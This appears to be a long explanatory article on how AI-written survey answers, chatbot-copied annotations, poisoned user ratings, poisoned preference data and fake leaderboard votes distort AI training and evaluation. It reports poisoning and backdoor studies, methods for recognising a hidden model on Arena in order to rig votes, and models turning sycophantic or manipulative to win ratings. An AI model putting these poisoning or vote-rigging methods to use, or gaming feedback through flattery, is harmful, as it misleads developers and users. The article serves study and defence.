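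Averages can be wrong too, especially when a survey compares two versions of a question. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment in which some people read about a possible US strike on a democracy and others about a strike on a non-democracy. Support was higher for striking the non-democracy, by about 10 percentage points among humans and 34 among his synthetic respondents. If synthetic respondents made up a tenth of a sample, the measured gap would rise from 10 points to about 12.

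Westwood attributes this to the model predicting what the researchers hoped to find. When he asked it to make that prediction, it was correct in more than 84% of trials. The model may instead have been repeating an exaggerated version of what it had learned about public opinion. Either way, agents can make a difference between groups look bigger, whereas careless people who answer at random make it look smaller. The exaggeration is harder to notice when the researcher expected the difference.

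Evidence from real respondents is more mixed. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users wrote longer open-ended answers, with a median of 31 words against 12, and covered four themes instead of one. But their answers were more alike. Only 11% included a request for drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 30% of the other answers. On multiple-choice questions, suspected users were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules.

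Those multiple-choice answers may not have come from a chatbot. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other respondents, yet the leading chatbots got it right when Xu and Malkin tested them. Some people probably had a chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

### What this means for satisfaction surveys about AI products

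AI agents and careless respondents cause different errors in a company's user surveys. Suppose a survey collects 1,000 responses, each rating an AI assistant from one to five stars and stating whether it has ever caused the user serious harm. Among genuine users, the average rating is 3.5 stars, a fifth give one or two stars, and 1% report serious harm. The table shows the results if a tenth of the responses come from agents that always give four stars and report no harm, or from people who click at random.

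| Who answers | Average rating | One or two stars | Report serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users only | 3.50 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 10% agents | 3.55 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 10% random clickers | 3.45 | 22% | 5.9% |

The average barely changes in either case. But random clickers make serious harm look almost six times as common as it is, because half of them answer "yes" to a question that almost every genuine user answers "no". Agents that choose the usual answer make it look slightly less common than it is. A safety team that found a rate of 5.9% might spend months looking for a problem that most of the respondents who reported it never had.

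The numbers are invented, and real agents might not be so polite. Still, the researchers in the Stanford account first noticed AI answers partly because the answers were "suspiciously nice" and lacked the usual snark. A product team reads open comments largely to find out what annoys people, so it would lose some of its most useful feedback.

People who use chatbots to answer surveys may like AI more than others do, which could also skew surveys of opinions about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 once the researchers removed the respondents who failed, close to the supervised group's 0.86.

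Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign that AI responses can distort a survey. It may be, but a person who pasted in an answer from ChatGPT could sincerely think that doing so is fine. An AI company that excludes everyone who shows signs of using a chatbot may exclude some of its keenest customers and get a rating that is too low, but keeping them all would also keep answers from agents that have never had a use for the product.

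Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are probably the most exposed to AI-written responses, because no panel checks respondents' identities. In September 2025, one team shared a survey on foot care through social media and professional groups, expecting about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that 32 arrived in the first three weeks and that the total reached 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected but didn't prove that AI had written most of the responses. An AI company that posts a feedback form on social media runs the same risk, and a smaller jump in responses would be much easier to miss.

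## What happens when paid annotators pass off model output as their own judgment?

AI companies also pay people, called annotators, to pick the better of two chatbot answers or to mark messages as abusive or harmless, and use the results to train and test models. When an annotator lets a chatbot choose, the company pays human rates for synthetic labels.

Annotators who are paid per item have an incentive to use a model, because they earn more per hour if they finish faster. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 for a summary that they expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the task into a chatbot and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour. An annotator choosing between two long answers about tax law could also save time by having a chatbot read them.

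### Why the buyer may not notice

A preference label can be a single click, so a text detector has nothing to examine. The buyer usually can't mark the label right or wrong either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that people can legitimately prefer different answers, and that the finished model's performance reveals little about any one annotator. Researchers have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, so a few odd labels don't stand out.

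Buyers often resort to measuring how often annotators agree. Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. Two honest annotators then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If three in ten annotators flip coins instead, agreement falls to 54%, and the buyer may suspect a problem. But if those three in ten copy a chatbot that picks A, agreement rises to 67%. The labels then look better than honest ones, although B's share has dropped from 30% to 21%.

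Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another. They designed this check to catch annotators who get tired and answer at random. A chatbot's answers are more consistent than random ones, so an annotator who copies them could well pass.

Asking annotators to stand by their choices may not expose cheating either, because even honest people often accept choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also trained small reward models on partly corrupted labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, but pairwise accuracy, the standard test of how often a reward model picks the preferred answer, hardly changed.

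### How common is it?

Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked MTurk workers to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They received 46 different summaries from 44 people. To detect machine-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 (46%) as synthetic at the usual cut-off and 15 (33%) at a much stricter one. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

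A larger study followed on Prolific in July. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task to see what would discourage people from using one.

| Instructions | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
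|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

(Estimated share using a language model. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points.)

Directly asking workers not to use a model, combined with an obstacle to using one, cut model use by almost half. The indirect request did little by itself. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 who had left near-certain evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it. The 2025 version in *Communications of the ACM* adds that workers who admitted using a model spent 22% less time on the task, which for a fixed fee means 28% more pay per hour.

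Some of these obstacles are less effective now that chatbots can read images. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that somebody used a chatbot. When Xu and Malkin did this for their MTurk survey in 2025, the quality of the answers fell.

The figure of a third also comes from a summary-writing task. Chatbots save the most effort on writing, so the figure is not an estimate for preference labels. The evidence from companies that sell such labels is mostly anecdotal. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by *Inc.* described contractors for the labelling company Scale AI submitting large amounts of "spam" to a Google project between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the people who submitted it still got paid.

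For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another said "tons" of people had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches.

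The contractors who check other people's work on these projects have instructions not to use AI detectors, which an internal document calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. Caution about detectors makes sense when a false positive can lead to someone losing their job, but checking wording and dashes doesn't help if the annotator only clicked on an answer.

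Academic researchers have the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowds of online workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from a language model. Most of the 44 excluded such responses, but six kept them with no special treatment. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey, too.)

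The share of commercial preference labels that annotators took from a model and passed off as their own is unknown. The firings include only people who were caught, and the 44% is a share of researchers, not of labels.

### When people's labels drift towards the model's

A model can influence annotators' labels even when they don't cheat. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 quotes from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccines. Annotators marked which themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or advice from family. Five people annotated each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

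Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions in a line of text, in a line that disclosed their AI origin, or as highlighted boxes on the form. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on the format.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the labels. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in plain text. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of test. GPT-4's largest gain on a single theme was on health education by community organisations, where its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The scores rose because the labels had shifted towards the models' suggestions, not because either model had improved.

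Conclusions about the speakers changed too. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Some of the suggestions may have been good. An annotator with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one, and would be right to add it after a reminder. The unaided labels were also an imperfect standard, because people often disagreed about these themes. But a buyer can't tell from a score of 0.79 how much of the agreement comes from good suggestions and how much from deference.

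The annotators also had to make their own judgments, and they took longer with suggestions than without, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. An annotator who submits a chatbot's answer unread saves time, and the resulting label is entirely the model's.

Suppose a company is choosing between two filters for abusive messages. Judged against honest human labels, filter A is right 80% of the time and filter B 85%. But three in ten of the labels come from annotators who copied a chatbot that runs on the same model as A and gives the same verdicts. On those labels A scores 100%. B matches them only 71% of the time, if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. The measured scores are then

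A: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%

B: 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 71% = 81%

and the company buys the worse filter. A reward model trained on such labels would likewise learn partly what the chatbot prefers.

### Giving credit only for what a model can't predict

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that works even when an annotation is a single click. It builds on peer prediction methods, which score people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody knows the right answers. Scoring plain agreement would reward everyone who copied the same chatbot, so this version credits a worker only for agreement beyond what a model's answer already predicts.

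1. The buyer has a language model answer the same questions as the workers.
2. The buyer groups the questions by the model's answer, for instance putting together all those where it chose A.
3. Within each group, the buyer measures how often a worker agrees with another worker on the same question.
4. From this, the buyer subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the other worker's answer to a different question in the group.
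5. The worker's score is the average over the groups, weighted by how many questions fall into each.

Two honest workers might both choose A on the same 70% of the questions where the model chose A, and both choose B on the other 30%, perhaps because they notice an error that the model missed. They would agree on every question. Their answers to different questions would match 58% of the time by chance, so each would score 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

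A worker who copies the model chooses A every time. This matches an honest worker's answer on 70% of the questions, but it also matches 70% of the time when the questions are different, so the score is zero. Two copiers who agree on everything score 1 − 1, which is also zero. So does someone who flips coins. (Where there are more than two possible answers, the method first learns from the data which pairs of answers tend to occur together.)

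The method assumes that the questions are of a similar kind, that several people answer each one, and that workers are alike enough to be compared fairly. An honest person with unusual tastes could therefore score badly.

It also needs honest workers to have something in common that the model lacks. After the buyer accounts for the model's answer, two careful workers' answers must still be more closely related than two copied answers, or a copied answer and a careful one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, careful work earns a higher expected score than simple cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest.

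Some cheats form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's, and protecting against them requires a much stronger condition. The buyer's model answers must account for nearly all of the relationship between different cheats' answers, and between those answers and the truth. This condition generally failed when Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested it on real data. Even two answers from the same model remained related after the researchers accounted for a third. The weaker condition needed for simpler cheats generally held, provided the buyer used the same model as the cheats.

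The main test used 10,461 human-labelled comparisons of chatbot answers, with some of the annotators replaced by simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of annotators copied GPT-4, up to a fifth guessed, and up to a fifth mostly gave the most common answer. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores above a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new method averaged 0.85, and the best older method averaged 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 0.77 or lower, while every older method scored 0.45 or lower, which means it ranked cheats above honest annotators more often than not. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the new method beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02.

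An AUC of 0.85 means that a cheat outscores an honest worker in 15% of such pairs. That error rate is far too high to justify firing people over a low score, but a buyer could use the scores to decide whose work to examine. The cheats were simulated, and some of the supposedly honest annotators may already have been cheating.

The method works less well when few annotators cheat or when each cheat uses a different model. In those cases, older methods can do better. A buyer who doesn't know which model the cheats use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest score.

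A deeper weakness is that honest people may agree with the model. In the example above, if both honest workers had chosen A whenever the model did, they would have scored zero, just like the copiers. Such agreement will be common on questions with clear answers, and will become more common on matters of taste as models get better at predicting what people like. GPT-4 was the strongest model in these tests, so the 0.85 may not hold for a 2026 chatbot. If models become much better than people at a task, the only thing honest workers share beyond the model's answer may be their mistakes, which the method would reward.

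### What if the model's labels are good?

One could argue that undisclosed model use doesn't matter if the model's judgments are good. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, and workers told directly not to use a model kept fewer keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating.

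Developers who openly combine models and people also get good results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several ways of labelling preferences against a trusted set of human labels. On objective tasks, people working with models matched the trusted labels 87% of the time, people alone 81%, and models alone 75%. On the other tasks, the figures were 77%, 76% and 63%. Adding models helped more on the objective tasks, where models can look up facts.

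This is a good argument for using model labels, but not for hiding where they came from. A developer who knows which model produced a label can avoid grading that model against it, and can pay people only for questions where their opinion adds something.

Copying from a chatbot also removes the benefit of combining several people's judgments. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of picking the answer most users would prefer, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority vote is then right 84% of the time. If all five secretly copy the same answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each label is more accurate, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time. The buyer has also paid five people for a single answer that the chatbot could have supplied directly for much less.

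## Can false user ratings change how a model behaves?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, whose training had given extra influence to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode shows how much ratings can change a model's behaviour. These clicks came from real users, but training responds to a false thumbs-up just as it does to a sincere one.

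OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

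A new signal can weaken an old one without altering it. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, the frank answer wins by 1.00 to 0.96. If the weight rises to 0.6, flattery wins by 1.14 to 1.10. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

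Before the release, OpenAI tested several candidates on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the answers of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly.

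OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. HH did well on the tests OpenAI did run, so the case against it rested on a few experts' impressions. The company sided with the users and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to change course, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That version had problems too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

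The user test failed as a safeguard because, much like the new training signal, it measured whether people liked an answer at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A test on real users would be a better check against fake ratings, since real users have no particular reason to like the answers those ratings reward. But it would probably miss a false claim about an obscure subject that few testers ask about.

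### From a heart to a new model

Meta has described its own process in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). People can attach a heart emoji to answers from the Meta AI chatbot, though only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers collected a million conversations, including 100,000 in which the chatbot's answer had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to get one.

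This reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing harmful requests, because people rarely react positively to refusals. The researchers tried filtering out the examples that caused this, but it helped only a little. In the end they did no major filtering, kept even the feedback they considered adversarial, and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but each with a different weight for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

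| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

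Hearts are so rare that a small number of false ones can make a difference. At a rate of 0.1%, a million answers receive 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% increase is 97 more. About 100 false hearts for one version would have produced the same increase. But Meta assigned users to versions at random, so somebody with many fake accounts would have boosted all three versions about equally, unless they could tell them apart.

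Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model, alongside other checks, to decide which future versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in how often users gave hearts. If false hearts had skewed the reward model, they would affect both training and release decisions.

User feedback can change a model within hours. Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each version must first pass automated tests that check whether it has got worse, but five hours leaves little time for an expert to notice that something seems wrong with it.

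### What could one user change?

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, mostly at MIT, asked whether an ordinary user could plant something specific in a model. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers or access the training system. The researchers simulated the attacker's ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the mixture. They checked the results on another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

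In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious. The table gives how often Zephyr then produced what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 65% (5% before) | Usual answers |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Usual answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have seen nothing wrong.

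The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, Zephyr still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to counteract them.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use, because they show the model the false statement. When the researchers asked about the invented animal or the financial news without offering answer choices, Zephyr gave its usual answers, even after training on 5,000 ratings that were 40% malicious. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false content appeared in 16% of its answers. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended programming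 tasks after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to override facts it has already learned.

The result also depends on the training method. The main tests used KTO, which trains a model on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. This is much weaker than the KTO result, though the researchers call the two comparable.

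### How realistic was the test?

In the main tests, one person supplied a tenth of all the feedback, with no limit on how many ratings they could give. A commercial developer has far more users and may train on only a sample of their ratings. If it used one in 50, an attacker would need about 5,000 malicious ratings to get 100 of them into the training data.

Ratings were also the only thing that guided the training. At Meta, hearts competed with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the hearts affected the chatbot only through a reward model. If the chatbot never writes during training that the invented animal exists, the reward model has no such answer to score. KTO, by contrast, trains directly on the answers that users rated.

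On the other hand, Meta's experience suggests that developers don't always filter heavily. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test, and they have contacted major providers about the problem. Their study is good evidence that user ratings can plant specific behaviour in a small model, but we can't infer from it how many ratings it would take to do the same to ChatGPT.

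### When attackers can write the answers too

Earlier studies gave the attacker more power. Many developers use public collections of preference data, and a contributor may be able to supply both the answers and the choice between them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added false comparisons to two such collections, one of which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. They added the equivalent of 1–5% of the original data to try to make a model mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably.

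In 80–95% of cases, the resulting reward models scored the planted kind of answer higher than the one people had chosen. Reward models trained on clean data did so in 14–31% of cases on one collection and 62–67% on the other. On ordinary comparisons, the corrupted and clean models were both about 72% accurate.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model with each corrupted reward model. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, which happened in 18 of 24 cases. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model included the target's name in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant. A developer would surely notice such frequent and irrelevant mentions.

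Corrupting the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the name fairly often. Baumgärtner and colleagues put the threshold at about 5% of answers. This fits the MIT finding that ratings could encourage insecure code more easily than belief in an invented animal.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested a similar attack on 22 models. The attack altered 3% of the comparisons so that a model would mention a chosen term whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Averaged over four terms, mentions rose by less than one percentage point for one model and by 82 points for another. The effect also varied by term within a single model. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentions of Trump rose by 47 points, while mentions of immigration rose by less than one point.

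Fu and colleagues found that mentions rise exponentially with the share of false comparisons. They conclude that even a tiny amount of false data can greatly change a model, but exponential growth starts slowly. Their formula for Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no false data, 0.07% when false comparisons make up 0.1% of the data, and 4.5% when they make up 3%. They also changed the share and the number of false comparisons together, so their results don't show which one matters.

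Larger models aren't reliably safer. PoisonBench tested models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were generally more susceptible to false training data, except in the Gemma-2 family.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reported less alarming results from a more recent test, in which a tenth of the comparisons rewarded unprompted hostility towards AI. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model, although both had learned to favour the planted answer in nearly all the false comparisons. A model can evidently learn to prefer an answer without often writing it.

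### Scattered and concentrated ratings

Reward models tolerate random errors better than these results might suggest, because such errors mostly cancel out, as careless annotators' mistakes can. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that reward models' performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels were reversed at random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard test only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

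Suppose a developer has a million comparisons from users. Only 200 concern one small software company, and honest users choose the answer that recommends the company 20% of the time. Somebody then adds 1,000 false choices.

The false choices have little effect if they cover every subject and always favour the longer answer. If honest users preferred longer answers 60% of the time, the false choices would raise the share in the data to only 60.04%.

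If all 1,000 false choices concern the software company, the answers recommending it win 1,040 of 1,200 comparisons, or 87%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score of an answer recommending the company goes from 1.39 below its rival's to 1.87 above it. The false choices are 0.1% of the collection in both cases, but here they make up 83% of the choices about this company.

Even 1,000 is more than the attacker needs. If n honest comparisons concern a subject and a share p of them favour the attacker's answer, a tie takes

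false choices = n × (1 − 2p)

which here is 200 × (1 − 0.4) = 120, or about one in every 8,300 comparisons. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole collection, so collecting another million comparisons about cookery and tax law wouldn't help.

The example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a reward model doesn't learn about each company separately. Honest choices about other software companies would teach it that people dislike unprompted recommendations, which would weaken the effect of the false choices.

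*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in pretraining, the stage before anyone rates a model's answers. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments with later stages of training had similar results.

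Bad labels also do more harm on close decisions. Wu found that reversing 30% of the labels in a collection left the reward signal largely intact when those labels were for the clearest choices, but nearly destroyed it when they were for the closest ones. This suggests that an attacker who picked the right comparisons would need fewer of them, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) develops attacks based on that idea. It also cites a theoretical result that attackers who can only add new comparisons may need to add many.

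Harmful feedback can also come mainly from certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs or steal. Most users rewarded good advice, but gullible ones rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. The users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, which made gullible users easier to identify than they might be in real life. Such a problem would be almost impossible to detect from the average rating across all users.

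Scattered ratings become dangerous when they all favor the same behavior. In GPT-4o's case, a mild preference for agreement in ratings on many subjects was probably enough to change the model's whole personality. Attackers would need an enormous number of fake ratings to have such a broad effect. They would need far fewer to promote one product, and the results would be harder to notice.

### Has anyone done this on purpose?

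Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which learns from user reports, by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked, and a spam filter is much simpler than a chatbot.

There is less evidence about deployed chatbots. Han and colleagues describe some of the feedback Meta received as adversarial, but they don't report that it changed the chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for an answer that broke its safety rules, though the user may have been sincere. The attacks by Hillel, Baumgärtner, Fu and their colleagues were all experiments on models the researchers had trained themselves.

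Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. That would stop one person from supplying 200 ratings through a single account, but not through 200 accounts. He also suggests comparing each new model with the old one on the same inputs, and testing the new model on a fixed set of examples that it must get right, though this test catches only the problems those examples cover.

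Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the reward model and the language model on data from different sources. In their experiments, a clean reward model rarely chose planted answers until the language model was producing them most of the time.

Training methods that tolerate random errors may not help much against deliberate ones. Fu and colleagues tested one designed for noisy labels, and it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier defences for stored preference data dealt mostly with random noise, and proposes a method to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

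Developers could also have another model discard suspicious ratings, but that might remove some of the most useful ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without users' comments. The comments helped the models fix the problems users had raised, but AI judges often preferred the versions that still had those problems. A filter that relied on such judges could discard an honest complaint because the judge's rating differed from the user's.

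## Can fake votes move a public AI leaderboard?

Enough false votes on Arena, the site where visitors compare unnamed models, could raise a model's rank without any change to its answers. Researchers have raised ranks this way in simulations, but no one has publicly confirmed a case on the live site.

### From votes to points

Arena, formerly LMArena, has more than 5 million users a month. Visitors read two answers and can then vote for either one, call a tie or say that both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). They can also compare two models whose names they know, but those votes don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

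Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together and reports the strengths in points on the chess scale. If one model wins a share w of its votes against another,

lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Suppose two models are equally good, so each wins half of the honest votes between them. If 5% of the votes are fake and always favour model A, its win rate becomes 0.95 × 50% + 5% = 52.5%, a lead of about 17 rating points.

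On the real leaderboard each model faces many opponents, so false votes in a single pairing would matter less. A would gain the full 17 points only if false votes made up 5% of its votes against all its opponents and those opponents were about as strong as A. With the same share of false votes, a model that wins 60% of its honest votes would gain about 15 points.

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, a 5% share of false votes could have lifted the model in fourth place, Meta's Muse Wonder, roughly level with the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The top four models had 1,527, 1,520, 1,513 and 1,511 points that week, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

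The published margins of error wouldn't have revealed fake votes. IT之家 reported that in early September the top model, Claude Fable 5, had 1,507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes. Adding about 1,430 fake votes would have made 5% of its new total fake and narrowed the margin slightly. The second-place model had 72,099 votes, so reaching the same share would have taken about 3,800 fake votes.

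### What is a higher rank worth?

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that these rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets and, ultimately, its revenue. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

People who don't own a model can profit from fake votes too. Kalshi and Polymarket, where users bet on future events, both take bets on what will top Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. A similar bet for the end of 2025 attracted 12,396 traders and $6 million in trading, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*. Polymarket will check the leaderboard at noon, New York time, and break a tie in rank by comparing the scores before rounding, according to DeFi Rate, so a fraction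 of a point could decide who gets paid. A gambler only needs the false votes to work at noon on that day, whereas a company would want its model to stay near the top for months while honest votes keep arriving.

### How many votes would it take?

To vote for a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that models can often be identified even when their names are hidden. Asking a model which one it is usually works, but Arena throws out votes on answers that contain a model's name. The researchers instead trained simple classifiers on the words that each of 22 models tends to use, and could pick out a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. A model's own developer could probably do better, since it can keep a record of the model's answers.

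The researchers, who included several of Arena's creators, then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million real past votes from the site. The simulated attacker voted for the target (or against it, to push it down) whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
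| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to send about 65 prompts for each vote on the target model, because the site had well over a hundred models and rarely picked that one. The real number may be lower for a leading model, since Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

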